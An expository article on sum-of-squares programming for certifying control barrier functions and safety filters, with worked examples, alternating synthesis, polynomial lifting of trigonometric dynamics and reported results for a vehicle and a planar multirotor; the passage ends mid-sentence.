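# Sum-of-squares programming for safe controllers and barrier certificates in learned control, and where it stops scaling

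## How a safety condition on polynomials becomes a semidefinite program

Sum-of-squares programming is a way to prove by computer that a polynomial is never negative. The computer tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which it finds by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which efficient algorithms exist. Control engineers use the method because many of the guarantees they want require an inequality to hold at infinitely many states. For instance, a quadrotor must never tilt too far for its motors to right it, whatever its speed and position. A sum-of-squares proof covers a whole region of states, while simulation tests the inequality along one trajectory at a time.

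Engineers now often fit a machine's model to data or train its controller by reinforcement learning, but good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in states that did not occur in training. Engineers can use sum-of-squares proofs to check these learned parts, but the mathematics is easiest to follow for a system whose equations are known exactly.

### Staying inside a set

The usual model of a controlled system is

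ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x lists the quantities that describe the machine (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is their rate of change, and u is the input that the controller chooses at each moment, such as a motor torque. The function f gives the motion without any input, and g gives the effect of the input. Actuators have limits, so u must come from a set U of allowed inputs, often a plain box such as |u| ≤ 2.

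The engineer starts with a list of unsafe states, but a system that is outside these states now may still be unable to avoid them later. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away has not crashed yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. The engineer therefore needs a smaller set that contains no unsafe states and that the system never has to leave. A function h describes this set, with h positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as this property.

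Forward invariance sounds like a statement about all future time, which would require solving the differential equation from every starting point. It reduces to a statement about the boundary. By the chain rule, h changes along a trajectory at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

which is a formula in x and u alone. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for a system whose controller is already in place, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. The theorem assumes that the gradient ∇h is nonzero on the boundary, and the assumption matters. Take a system that drifts to the right at constant speed, ẋ = 1, and let h = (1 − x)³, so that the set is everything up to x = 1. At x = 1 the gradient vanishes, hence ḣ = 0 and the inequality holds, yet the system drifts straight through the boundary.

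Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned the boundary condition into a practical tool. They were working on hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations, but the idea is clearest for a single set. A barrier certificate, with the safe side written as h ≥ 0, is a function that satisfies these conditions:

- h ≥ 0 at every state where the system may start;
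- h < 0 at every unsafe state;
- ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

The surface h = 0 then separates the trajectories from the unsafe region, which proves safety without computing the trajectories. In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, the system is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂, where p is an unknown constant between 0.9 and 1.1. It starts somewhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0) and must avoid a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). For p = 1, the starting disc contains a saddle point at (√3, 0). A trajectory can stay near this point arbitrarily long, so computing the reachable states over any finite time cannot determine exactly whether the system is safe. Prajna and Jadbabaie found a degree-four certificate that proves safety for every p in the range.

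Their theorem for the boundary condition does not mention the gradient, and the drifting system above is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. If the system starts at x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2 is unsafe, h = (1 − x)³ meets every condition. The version they solve by computer does not have this defect because of the form of its multipliers.

A barrier certificate in this sense concerns a system whose controller is already in place. When the input is still open, the corresponding object is a control barrier function (CBF), a function h for which some allowed input keeps the state in the set h ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues write the condition, in its simplest form, as follows: at every state there is a u in U with

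ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number, the barrier rate. (They allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.) Far inside the set h is large, so the state may head for the boundary quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary. Earlier definitions had asked for ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which forbids the state ever to come closer to the boundary than it already is. The looser condition costs nothing in generality: for a compact set with nonzero gradient on its boundary, Ames and colleagues state that if any controller can keep the state inside, then h satisfies the condition on the set for a suitable choice of that increasing function.

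A safety filter uses a CBF to correct the input from another controller, perhaps a learned one. If that controller proposes u₀, the filter applies the allowed input closest to u₀ that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. Because u enters the model linearly, this condition is a linear inequality in u, so the filter solves a small quadratic program at each step. Without input limits, the program has a closed-form solution. With input limits, a badly chosen h can leave no allowed input that satisfies the condition. The designer has to prove beforehand that this cannot happen, and can do so with sum-of-squares programming.

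### From nonnegativity to a matrix

Each of the conditions so far has the form "this function is nonnegative on that set". Even the simplest case, a single function on the whole space, is hard to check. Parrilo (2000), in *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, notes that no algorithm can decide the question for functions built freely from sines, exponentials and absolute values. An algorithm exists for polynomials, but its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. The problem is NP-hard for polynomials of degree four or higher, so unless P = NP, no method that always gives the right answer runs in polynomial time.

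To show that a polynomial p is nonnegative, we can test the stronger property of being a sum of squares (SOS), meaning that p = q₁² + … + qₘ² for some polynomials qᵢ. The two properties are equivalent for polynomials in one variable and for quadratic polynomials in any number of variables. Some other nonnegative polynomials are not SOS, so the test fails on them.

To look for the squares, list the monomials up to half the degree of p in a vector z(x) and write

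p(x) = z(x)ᵀ Q z(x)

with a symmetric matrix Q, the Gram matrix. If Q has no negative eigenvalue, its eigenvalue decomposition turns the right-hand side into a sum of squares. Conversely, any sum of squares can be multiplied out into such a Q.

Parrilo works this through for p = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴, which looks as if the negative term might spoil it. The monomials are x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The term x₁²x₂² can arise in two ways, as x₁² times x₂² or as x₁x₂ times itself, so the Gram matrix is not unique. Its rows are

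(2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0), (1, 0, 2λ − 1)

and every value of λ gives the same polynomial. With λ = 0 the last diagonal entry is −1 and the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which proves nothing either way. With λ = 3 the eigenvalues are all nonnegative, and the matrix yields

p = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

Any λ between about 0.77 and 3 would have served as well, though the decomposition would then look different.

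Finding a suitable λ is a semidefinite program (SDP). The unknowns are numbers and symmetric matrices, the constraints are linear equations and the requirement that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues, and the objective, if there is one, is linear. Any weighted average of two solutions that satisfy these constraints also satisfies them, so the problem is convex and a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Interior-point algorithms solve SDPs in time polynomial in their size, but that size grows quickly with the number of variables in the polynomials and their degree.

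In 2000, Parrilo credited the Gram matrix representation to earlier work and observed that the mathematicians who used it had solved the resulting matrix conditions with slow decision procedures. His contribution was to connect it with semidefinite programming and theorems from real algebraic geometry. He also stressed that matching coefficients in p = zᵀQz gives linear equations, which stay linear when the coefficients of p are themselves unknown but enter linearly. This property turned out to be decisive for control, because the solver can choose the polynomial and find the proof of its nonnegativity in one computation. Tools such as SOSTOOLS, a MATLAB package, keep track of the monomials and pass the SDP to a solver.

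### Multipliers: asking for nonnegativity only where it matters

A barrier condition usually has to hold only in a region or on a surface, and multipliers encode that restriction. To show that a polynomial p is nonnegative wherever a polynomial c is zero, it is enough to find a polynomial r, which may take either sign, such that p + rc is SOS, because p + rc equals p wherever c = 0.

Parrilo uses this to bound the distance from the point (1, 1) to the curve x³ − 8x − 2y = 0. He asks for the largest γ for which

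(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² − γ + (a + bx)(x³ − 8x − 2y)

is SOS, with a and b free. On the curve the last term disappears, so the squared distance is at least γ. The unknowns γ, a and b all enter linearly, and the SDP returns γ ≈ 1.472. A point on the curve near (−0.176, 0.702) attains this value, so the bound is exact, even though the original minimisation problem has other local optima in which an ordinary descent method could end up.

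For a region defined by c ≥ 0, the multiplier σ must be nonnegative, so we require it to be SOS. If p − σc is also SOS, then p ≥ σc ≥ 0 throughout the region, though p may be negative outside it. Control engineers call this step the S-procedure, after an older result in which p and c are quadratic and σ is a nonnegative constant.

With several inequalities c₁ ≥ 0, …, cₘ ≥ 0 one can give each its own SOS multiplier. More general certificates also multiply the inequalities with one another, and Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, point out the price: up to 2ᵐ terms, each with its own multiplier. Hence the interest in knowing when the short form is enough. Putinar's theorem answers this, and Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics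 via Polynomial Lifting*, state it in the form that barrier synthesis uses. Let K be the set where c₁, …, cₘ are nonnegative and d₁, …, dᵣ are zero. Assume that

- K is compact, that is, closed and bounded;
- the quadratic module of the description is Archimedean;
- p is strictly positive on K.

Then there are SOS polynomials σ₀, …, σₘ and arbitrary polynomials η₁, …, ηᵣ with

p = σ₀ + σ₁c₁ + … + σₘcₘ + η₁d₁ + … + ηᵣdᵣ.

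The quadratic module is the set of all polynomials of the form on the right-hand side. It is Archimedean if it contains N − ‖x‖² for some number N, which means that the chosen inequalities give an algebraic proof that K is bounded. An engineer who knows that K lies in a ball of radius R can make the module Archimedean by adding the inequality R² − ‖x‖² ≥ 0 to the list, which does not change K.

Strict positivity is harder to arrange. The interval from −1 to 1 can be described, though not in the simplest way, by (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. To prove that 1 − x² is nonnegative on it, we would need 1 − x² = σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²)³. Setting x = 1 gives σ₀(1) = 0, and since σ₀ is never negative, it has at least a double root there. The right-hand side then also has at least a double root at x = 1, but the left-hand side has only a single root, so the identity is impossible. The theorem does apply to 1 − x² + ε for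 any ε > 0, but the multipliers need ever higher degrees as ε shrinks.

Putinar's theorem sets no limit on the degrees of the multipliers, but an SDP needs one to keep the number of unknowns finite. If the solver finds an identity of the prescribed degree, the inequality is true, even if the theorem's hypotheses don't hold. If the solver finds that no such identity exists, the inequality may still be true, and the engineer can raise the degree and solve a larger program.

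With multipliers in hand, the whole safety problem fits into a short list. Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou, in *Safety Verification and Controller Synthesis for Systems with Input Constraints*, give one for a polynomial system with a polynomial controller u(x). Write the acceptable states as a(x) ≥ 0, the starting states as w(x) ≥ 0 and the input limits as e − Fu ≥ 0, row by row. The polynomials in the right-hand column must all be SOS:

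| What must hold | Polynomial that must be SOS |
|---|---|
| h < 0 outside the acceptable states | −h + σ₁a − ε₁ |
| h ≥ 0 at the starting states | h − σ₂w |
| ḣ > 0 where h = 0 | ∇h · (f + gu) + λ₁h − ε₂ |
| input limits hold where h = 0 | each row of e − Fu − λ₂h |

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are SOS multipliers, λ₁ and the entries of λ₂ are polynomials of any sign, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants that make the inequalities strict. The input limits bind only on the boundary because the certified controller has to act only there. Inside the set, Wang and colleagues let the system use any allowed input.

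The line for ḣ also explains why the drifting system is not a counterexample to the SOS program. The version in Prajna and Jadbabaie has no ε₂, but it also requires ḣ + λ₁h to be SOS after correction terms for the domain, so ḣ ≥ −λ₁h holds throughout the domain, not just on the boundary. Along any trajectory, λ₁ stays bounded over a finite time, so h can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it, whatever its gradient is. For ẋ = 1 and h = (1 − x)³, ḣ + λ₁h equals (1 − x)²(λ₁(1 − x) − 3), which is negative close to x = 1 for every polynomial λ₁, so a correctly working solver would reject this h.

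### An example small enough to do by hand

Take a system with one state and one input,

ẋ = x + u, |u| ≤ 2.

Without control, the state x moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further it is from zero. The task is to keep x between −1 and 1, so h = 1 − x² is a natural candidate barrier function. The controller is u = −kx, where the gain k is still to be chosen.

Under this controller ẋ = (1 − k)x, and therefore

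ḣ = −2x · (1 − k)x = 2(k − 1)x².

This is a square times the number 2(k − 1), so it is SOS exactly when k ≥ 1. No multiplier is necessary, because ḣ is then nonnegative everywhere, including on the boundary. At k = 1 the controller cancels the drift and the state does not move. The constant ε₂ in the table would exclude this case by requiring a gain slightly above 1, which is sensible in practice because at k = 1 even a tiny model error could make ḣ negative.

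Now the input limit. The controller must respect |kx| ≤ 2 for every x in the interval, which makes two inequalities, 2 − kx ≥ 0 and 2 + kx ≥ 0. Neither holds for all real x unless k = 0, so here a multiplier is indispensable. With a nonnegative constant s as multiplier for the region 1 − x² ≥ 0, the requirement is that

2 − kx − s(1 − x²) = (2 − s) − kx + sx²

be SOS. In the monomials 1 and x its Gram matrix has the rows

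(2 − s, −k/2), (−k/2, s).

A two-by-two symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are nonnegative. The diagonal asks for s between 0 and 2, and the determinant asks for s(2 − s) ≥ k²/4. The left-hand side is largest at s = 1, where it equals 1, and this allows k up to 2. At k = 2 the certificate is

2 − 2x = (1 − x)² + 1 · (1 − x²)

which anyone can check by multiplying out. Replacing x by −x gives the proof for the other inequality with the same s.

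So the program certifies every gain from 1 to 2. This is the full range of valid gains, since a gain above 2 would break the input limit at x = 1. The identity exists even though Putinar's theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem requires strict positivity on the interval, and 2 − 2x is zero at the endpoint x = 1.

The search for k and s is convex, and in this case one can draw it. The determinant condition rearranges to

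k²/4 + (s − 1)² ≤ 1

which describes a filled ellipse in the plane of k and s. The condition k ≥ 1 cuts off part of it, and what remains is a convex region. The entries of the Gram matrix and the number 2(k − 1) depend linearly on k and s, and that linearity is what makes the problem an SDP. An objective is easy to add. Maximising k returns k = 2 and s = 1; minimising it returns k = 1, with any s between about 0.13 and 1.87. The same holds for larger systems: with h fixed, Wang and colleagues search for all the coefficients of a polynomial controller and its multipliers at once, and every unknown enters linearly.

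The barrier rate also has a visible effect. Suppose the engineer asks for ḣ ≥ −αh on the whole line, not only between −1 and 1. Then

ḣ + αh = α + (2k − 2 − α)x²

has to be nonnegative for every x, which needs k ≥ 1 + α/2. With gains limited to 2, the rate α cannot exceed 2. The extra demand comes from the states outside the interval, where h is negative and the condition forces the controller to bring the state back. Inside the interval any k ≥ 1 satisfies the condition for every positive α. Whether to ask for recovery is a design choice, and it uses up some of the available input. Chaubey and colleagues note more generally that fixing a positive rate in advance can make the search for a barrier more restrictive than the boundary condition alone.

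Once the certificate exists, h can go into a safety filter and the linear controller can be set aside. For positive x the filter's condition −2x(x + u) ≥ −α(1 − x²) becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x²)/(2x) − x.

Suppose the proposed input is always 0 and α = 1. At x = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, so the filter leaves the input unchanged. At x = 0.9 the bound is about −0.79, so the filter replaces 0 with −0.79. With α = 5 it would apply only −0.37 at the same point, because a larger α allows a faster approach to the boundary. At x = 1 the bound is −1 for any α. The certified controller with k = 1 satisfies the condition at every state in the interval and never uses more than half of the available input, so the filter always has an admissible input.

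Everything above assumes that h = 1 − x² is chosen beforehand. If the solver must also find h, say in the form 1 − qx² with q unknown, then ḣ = 2q(k − 1)x² contains the product of q and k, and the search is no longer convex.

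## A turning vehicle and a planar multirotor: searching for barrier and controller by alternation

For most machines nobody can guess a good h, so the solver has to find h together with the controller. The coefficients of h then multiply those of the controller in ∇h · gu and those of the multipliers in λ₁h and λ₂h. Only the two conditions that constrain h on the unsafe states and the starting states stay linear in the unknown coefficients, because their multipliers appear only in products with known polynomials.

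The other conditions are bilinear. They are linear in h once the controller and the multipliers have fixed values, and linear in the controller and the multipliers once h has, but not in everything at once. This destroys convexity, as the system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 2 shows. Let h = c − x², so that the certified set is |x| ≤ √c and a larger c is better. With the controller u = −kx and a constant multiplier s, the input limit holds if

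(2 − sc) − kx + sx²

is SOS, which requires s ≥ 0, sc ≤ 2 and s(2 − sc) ≥ k²/4. Keep k = 1 for now. Then c = 4 with s = 0.25 is a solution, and so is c = 1 with s = 1.8. In a convex problem their average, c = 2.5 with s = 1.025, would be one too, but it is not, because sc is then about 2.56.

### Taking turns

The usual way out is an alternating search, which solves for one group of unknowns while the other keeps its last values. In the form that Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

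1. Start with a controller that respects the input limits and a guess for λ₁, and solve for a first h. If there is none, the search fails.
2. In the barrier step, keep the controller and the multipliers and solve for a new h. An extra condition, that h_new − σh_old is nonnegative for some SOS polynomial σ, makes the new certified set contain the old one.
3. In the controller step, keep the new h and solve for the controller and the multipliers.
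4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to an iteration limit. If either step has no solution, return the last complete result.

Each half-step is an SDP. Every completed round gives a valid certificate, so stopping early costs size but not safety.

On the small example the rounds can be done by hand. Start with c = 1 and k = 1. In the controller step, c is fixed and the solver may return any s that satisfies the condition. Suppose it returns s = 1/c, which makes the determinant of the Gram matrix as large as possible; interior-point solvers tend towards this point when they have no objective to pursue. In the barrier step, s is fixed and the largest admissible c is

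c_new = 2/s − 1/(4s²) = 2c − c²/4.

The successive values are 1, 1.75, 2.73, 3.60 and 3.96. The distance to 4 shrinks quickly, since each new distance is a quarter of the square of the old one. 4 is also the true limit, because at x = 2 the strongest input, u = −2, just cancels the drift, and further out no allowed input can stop the state from moving away.

The result depends on which solution the solver returns. At c = 1 the multiplier s ≈ 0.134 is as valid as s = 1, but it leaves no slack in the condition, so the next barrier step returns c = 1 again. The search also stalls at c = 16/9 if k stays at 1.5, because the input 1.5x reaches its limit of 2 at x = 4/3. A smaller k would allow a larger c, but the controller step keeps c fixed, so a smaller k is no better there and the solver may return 1.5 every time.

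Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, say that each half-step of their alternating search is convex, but that the whole search in general converges only to a local optimum. The stall at 16/9 is not even a local optimum, since a slightly smaller k together with a slightly larger c would improve on it. Clark, in *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, calls his alternating algorithm heuristic, a fair description of all these algorithms. He also objects that safety proofs built around a particular controller depend heavily on the choice of that controller, and his own conditions do not specify one.

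### Where the first certificate comes from

The search needs an initial barrier certificate to improve. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (Wang, Han and Egerstedt, 2018) studies how to bring a system to an equilibrium without entering unsafe states. It assumes a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that some controller can make decrease near the equilibrium. The first barrier is h = c − V, where V ≤ c is the largest such region in which a controller can make V decrease and which contains no unsafe state. Because the region's shape is tied to V, touching one obstacle stops it from growing in every direction.

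The alternating search then lets the shape change. With h fixed, the solver looks for the controller and multipliers that leave the largest margin in the barrier condition, which gives h more room to change in the next half-step. With the controller and multipliers fixed, it looks for the h whose Gram matrix has the largest trace. The trace is a proxy for the volume of the certified set, which usually has no explicit formula. One example is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u with three unsafe discs. The coefficients that Wang, Han and Egerstedt print give the starting ellipse an area of about 21 and the final one, which touches all three discs, an area of about 87. None of their examples has input limits, and their only suggestion for handling such limits is to bound the controller's coefficients.

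Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou start without a Lyapunov function. They first look for a controller that respects the input limits at every state. A non-constant polynomial cannot do this, because it is unbounded, so they divide a polynomial by a positive one. A second program then looks for an h that suits this controller. As printed, it requires ḣ, multiplied by a positive factor, to exceed a positive constant everywhere. No h can satisfy this when the acceptable states form a bounded set, because h then has a maximum inside the set, where its gradient vanishes and ḣ is zero. Adding a term λ₁h with a fixed positive λ₁ removes the conflict, since h is positive at its maximum, and they do mention 1 as a possible starting value for the multipliers. So a failed start does not show that the system has no certificate. When the start fails, they suggest raising the degrees or looking for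 a different first controller.

### Two models with sines and cosines

Chaubey and colleagues tried the search on two models whose equations contain a heading angle, on both of which the neural-network tool FOSSIL 2.0 had run into its time limit. The first is a vehicle that turns in the plane. Its state consists of the position (p₁, p₂), the speed v, the heading θ and the turn rate ω, with

ṗ₁ = v cos θ, ṗ₂ = v sin θ, v̇ = u₁, θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = u₂

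and both inputs between −1 and 1. The second is a planar multirotor with two rotors. Their combined thrust pushes it along its own axis, and the difference between them turns it:

v̇₁ = (u₁ + u₂) sin θ, v̇₂ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ − 2, θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = u₁ − u₂.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the velocity components, the inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the constant 2 is gravity in scaled units. Both machines must stay out of a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin.

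Sines and cosines are not polynomials, so the equations do not fit into an SOS program as they stand. Lifting removes the obstacle without any approximation. Introduce a = cos θ and b = sin θ as additional state variables. By the chain rule,

ȧ = −bω, ḃ = aω

and the vehicle's position now obeys ṗ₁ = va and ṗ₂ = vb, so every equation is a polynomial. The new variables have to satisfy a² + b² = 1, and this equation enters the SOS conditions with a multiplier of either sign. The equations of motion preserve it, because the derivative of a² + b² is −2abω + 2abω = 0, whereas a simple discrete-time step would move the pair off the circle. Since θ now appears nowhere except in its own equation, it can go. The vehicle's state grows from five variables to six and the multirotor's from six to seven.

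A certificate for the lifted system is valid for the original one, because every real state corresponds to a lifted state that satisfies the added equations. The converse can fail when the lifted system also includes states that never occur. If a model contains y = eˣ, for example, the polynomial relation available for y is y ≥ 0, which many other pairs (x, y) also satisfy. The proof has to cover those pairs too and may fail on them. For a heading, the sine and cosine pairs that occur are exactly the points on the unit circle, so lifting only adds one variable.

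Chaubey and colleagues instead keep θ and approximate its sine and cosine. They divide the headings into Q equal sectors and replace both functions in each sector with straight lines between their values at its ends. The error is at most 0.21 for four sectors and 0.019 for sixteen. The condition on ḣ must then hold in every sector for each of the four extreme combinations of the two errors, so sixteen sectors require 64 conditions, compared with one for the lifted model. The headings −π and π are the same direction, but a polynomial in θ can take different values at the two. Without a constraint to prevent this, the barrier had opposite signs in 38.66% of 10,000 pairs of otherwise identical states with these headings, so the same physical state was both inside and outside the certified set.

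### How much of the state space each method certified

The joint synthesis used an alternating search to find one barrier, h, of degree four and one controller of degree two. Coverage is the share of 10,000 states, drawn at random from a box around the obstacle, that lie in the certified set. The table lists the rounds and time each run took to come within one percentage point of its best coverage.

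| Model | Representation | Coverage | Rounds | Time (min) | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 sectors | 45.3% | 39 | 6.1 | 2.32 |
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 62 | 32.8 | 3.36 |
| Vehicle | lifted | 55.9% | 29 | 5.9 | 3.23 |
| Multirotor | 4 sectors | 49.4% | 80 | 35.4 | 4.58 |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 117 | 170.3 | 7.79 |
| Multirotor | lifted | 56.0% | 161 | 114.4 | 4.49 |

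Lifting gave the largest certified set for both models. With 10,000 samples, the random error in each coverage figure is about half a percentage point, so sampling does not explain the differences. The lifted search was also the fastest for the vehicle, but for the multirotor it took more than three times as long as the search with four sectors, and its coverage was 6.6 percentage points higher.

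The extra variable makes each polynomial longer. A polynomial of degree four has up to 126 monomials in five variables, 210 in six and 330 in seven. But lifting requires only about a tenth as many matrices to have no negative eigenvalue as sixteen sectors do. The number falls from 1,314 to 135 for the vehicle and from 1,524 to 156 for the multirotor. As a result, a round for the multirotor took 0.71 minutes with lifting, compared with 1.46 with sixteen sectors.

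After the search, Chaubey and colleagues held each certificate fixed and rechecked it in separate programs, raising the degree of the multipliers until the check succeeded. All the certificates passed at degree twelve, which is high for proofs about a barrier of degree four.

Coverage can also include states from which the multirotor cannot avoid leaving the box, even though the certificate keeps the state away from the obstacle only while it remains inside. The box holds positions up to 2 and velocities up to 10 in each direction, and the program does not require the state to stay there. For example, a multirotor near the edge that flies outwards at speed 10 leaves the box whatever the controller does, because its thrust of at most 4 cannot stop it in time.

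The second method in the comparison avoids bilinear products. Wajid and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Successive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, build the certified set from several barriers. As Chaubey and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a sample of states and a finite list of constant inputs, such as "accelerate and turn left". With a constant input and a barrier rate set in advance, the only unknowns are h and multipliers of known polynomials, so the search is convex. Each accepted barrier covers some of the samples, and the search continues with the rest. A later barrier needs to satisfy its condition on ḣ only outside the sets already certified, because a state that enters one of those sets is safe anyway. Wajid and Sankaranarayanan also guarantee bounds on transit times, so that the controller does not switch between inputs arbitrarily fast.

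Chaubey and colleagues ran this method with both the piecewise and lifted representations, and the lifted one again did better. With 50 samples, its coverage was 96.3% for the vehicle and 98.9% for the multirotor, compared with 80.6% and 81.1% for the piecewise one. With 1,000 samples, its coverage exceeded 99% for both systems, compared with 97.7% and 94.4%. For the vehicle, the lifted representation needed 7 barriers instead of 26 and took 0.20 minutes instead of 1.89. For the multirotor, it needed 6 barriers instead of 15 and took 0.43 minutes instead of 1.79.

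These figures look far better than the joint synthesis's 56%, but Chaubey and colleagues matched the test conditions only within each method, so the figures can't be compared exactly across methods. A union of several sets can take shapes that a set defined by a single degree-four polynomial cannot. They ran closed-loop tests only for the joint synthesis, whose single barrier and controller fit directly into a safety filter.

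### Choosing the barrier rate last

Wang, Han and Egerstedt had to choose the barrier rate α before the search. Their program requires ḣ + (α − σ)h ≥ 0, where σ is an SOS multiplier that restricts the condition to the certified set, so the factor multiplying h can vary with the state but never exceed α. Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou remove this limit by letting the solver choose any polynomial as λ₁. On a two-state example with input limits, they confirmed with a further SOS proof that the set from the fixed-rate program lay strictly inside the set from their own program. The comparison somewhat favours their program, because the fixed-rate program maximised α rather than the size of the set.

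A free λ₁ creates a new question when the certificate goes into a safety filter, which needs some rate to work with. Using λ₁(x) itself is safe but clumsy. Wherever it is negative inside the set, the filter would force h to increase and so push the vehicle away from an obstacle that may be nowhere near. Chaubey and colleagues solve one more SOS program, which finds the smallest constant λ̄ that it can prove to be at least λ₁ throughout the certified set. For any α ≥ λ̄ the certified controller u(x) satisfies

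ḣ + αh ≥ (α − λ₁)h ≥ 0

so the filter's ordinary condition has a solution at every certified state. The engineer no longer guesses a rate before the search and repeats the search when the guess was bad. The rate becomes a choice within an interval, made when the certificate is finished. The upper end of the interval comes from the fact that a digital controller acts only at intervals.

### Safety between sampling instants

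A computer measures the state every T seconds and holds the input constant in between. A filter that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh at each measurement can still let the state cross the boundary before the next one. For example, suppose the system is ẋ = x + u with h = 1 − x², T = 0.05 and α = 20, the state is at x = 0.9, and the proposed input is 2. The condition allows ẋ up to 20 · 0.19/1.8 ≈ 2.11, so the filter reduces the input to u ≈ 1.21. But ẋ increases with x while the input stays constant, and 0.05 seconds later the state is at x ≈ 1.008, outside the safe set.

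The remedy is a margin ν in the condition, which becomes ḣ ≥ −αh + ν. Suppose that the second derivative of h along the trajectory cannot fall below −η during the hold. Integrating twice gives, at time τ after the measurement,

h(τ) ≥ (1 − ατ)h(0) + ντ − ητ²/2.

With ν = Tη/2 the last two terms add up to ητ(T − τ)/2, which is never negative during the hold. The first term is nonnegative as long as αT ≤ 1. Together with the bound from the search, this gives the interval

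λ̄ ≤ α ≤ 1/T.

In the example, the largest η over all inputs the filter might choose is about 25, so ν is about 0.62. The filter then applies u ≈ 0.86, and the state ends the hold at 0.990, inside the set.

The margin guarantees safety for one interval at a time, provided that the filter has an admissible input at the start of the interval. The certificate does not guarantee that such an input exists, because on the boundary, where h is zero, the filter requires ḣ ≥ ν but the certified controller ensures only ḣ ≥ 0. For example, in the largest set for ẋ = x + u, with c = 4, even the strongest input gives ḣ = 0 at x = 2, so no input satisfies the tightened condition. Chaubey and colleagues note in general terms that building a reserve in ḣ into the synthesis would let the filter keep finding admissible inputs but would shrink the certified set.

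Both models use T = 0.05 seconds, which caps the rate α at 20 per second. The lower end of the interval for α is 0.65 for the lifted vehicle and 3.06 for the lifted multirotor. With sixteen sectors, it is 2.80 for the vehicle and 1.23 for the multirotor. All four values are well below the cap, and α was set to 19.98 to interfere as little as possible.

### The filter in closed loop

In the simulations, a simple controller steers towards a goal, and its direct path runs through the disc-shaped obstacle. Chaubey and colleagues generated 500 start and goal pairs and kept those whose start was covered by both certificates, which left all 500 for the vehicle and 443 for the multirotor. The filter found an admissible input at every step, and no trajectory touched the obstacle. The filter's median running time was at most 9.2 milliseconds and its 95th percentile at most 13.4, out of the 50 available.

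The choice of representation made a large difference for the vehicle and a slight one for the multirotor. The vehicle reached the goal within 30 seconds in all 500 runs with the lifted certificate, but in only 92 with the sixteen-sector certificate. The median intervention, measured as the squared change to the input accumulated over the run, was 4.3 with the lifted certificate and 19.6 with the sectors. Chaubey and colleagues attribute this to the sectors, which make the barrier more cautious for some headings than for others. The multirotor reached the goal in 386 runs with the lifted certificate and 366 with the sectors. Its median intervention was 0.59 with the lifted certificate and 0.77 with the sectors, and the median time to the goal was the same. An intervention affects the multirotor's position only through thrust, tilt and velocity, which may smooth out the differences.

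The median clearance between the vehicle and the obstacle fell from 31 centimetres with sectors to about one millimetre with lifting. Chaubey and colleagues take this as a sign of less wasted space, which is true within the model. A millimetre was enough in their simulations because they simulated the same equations that the certificate assumes. It would not be enough on a real vehicle, whose model is never exact, unless the certificate also allowed for the model's errors. A smaller concern is that they computed the η in the margin ν by a numerical search for the worst case, not by a proof, so safety between samples in these runs depends on the quality of that search.

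### Enlarging a backup set

Chun and colleagues use alternation for a different kind of filter, called a backup filter. It relies on a small backup set that a simple backup controller is known to keep invariant. At each step, the filter simulates the backup controller for a few seconds and allows an input only if the machine could still return safely to the backup set. This protects a region larger than the backup set, but a tiny backup set or a conservative backup controller still makes the filter conservative. Chun and colleagues enlarge the backup set offline to reduce this conservatism.

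They look for a polynomial controller and a function h(t, x) = γ − V(t, x), whose set h ≥ 0 may change over a horizon of one or two seconds. At the start of the horizon, the set must contain the old backup set and no unsafe state. At later times it must lie inside the initial set, and at the end it must lie inside the old backup set. The controller must respect the input limits and keep h from decreasing along trajectories in the set. A state in the initial set then reaches the old backup set within the horizon, and the old backup controller takes over from there, so the initial set can serve as the new backup set.

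Here too, some of the unknowns multiply one another: V multiplies the controller and several multipliers. The first half-step fixes V and searches for the controller, the multipliers and the largest level γ. Because γ multiplies some of the multipliers, the solver bisects on γ and solves an SDP for each value. The second half-step fixes these results and searches for a new V whose initial set contains the old one.

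The search has to begin with a certified set, and the old backup set supplies it. In the first example, a double integrator, the input is an acceleration between −1 and 1 and the position x₁ must not become positive. The backup controller brakes at full strength, u = −1, and the backup set is

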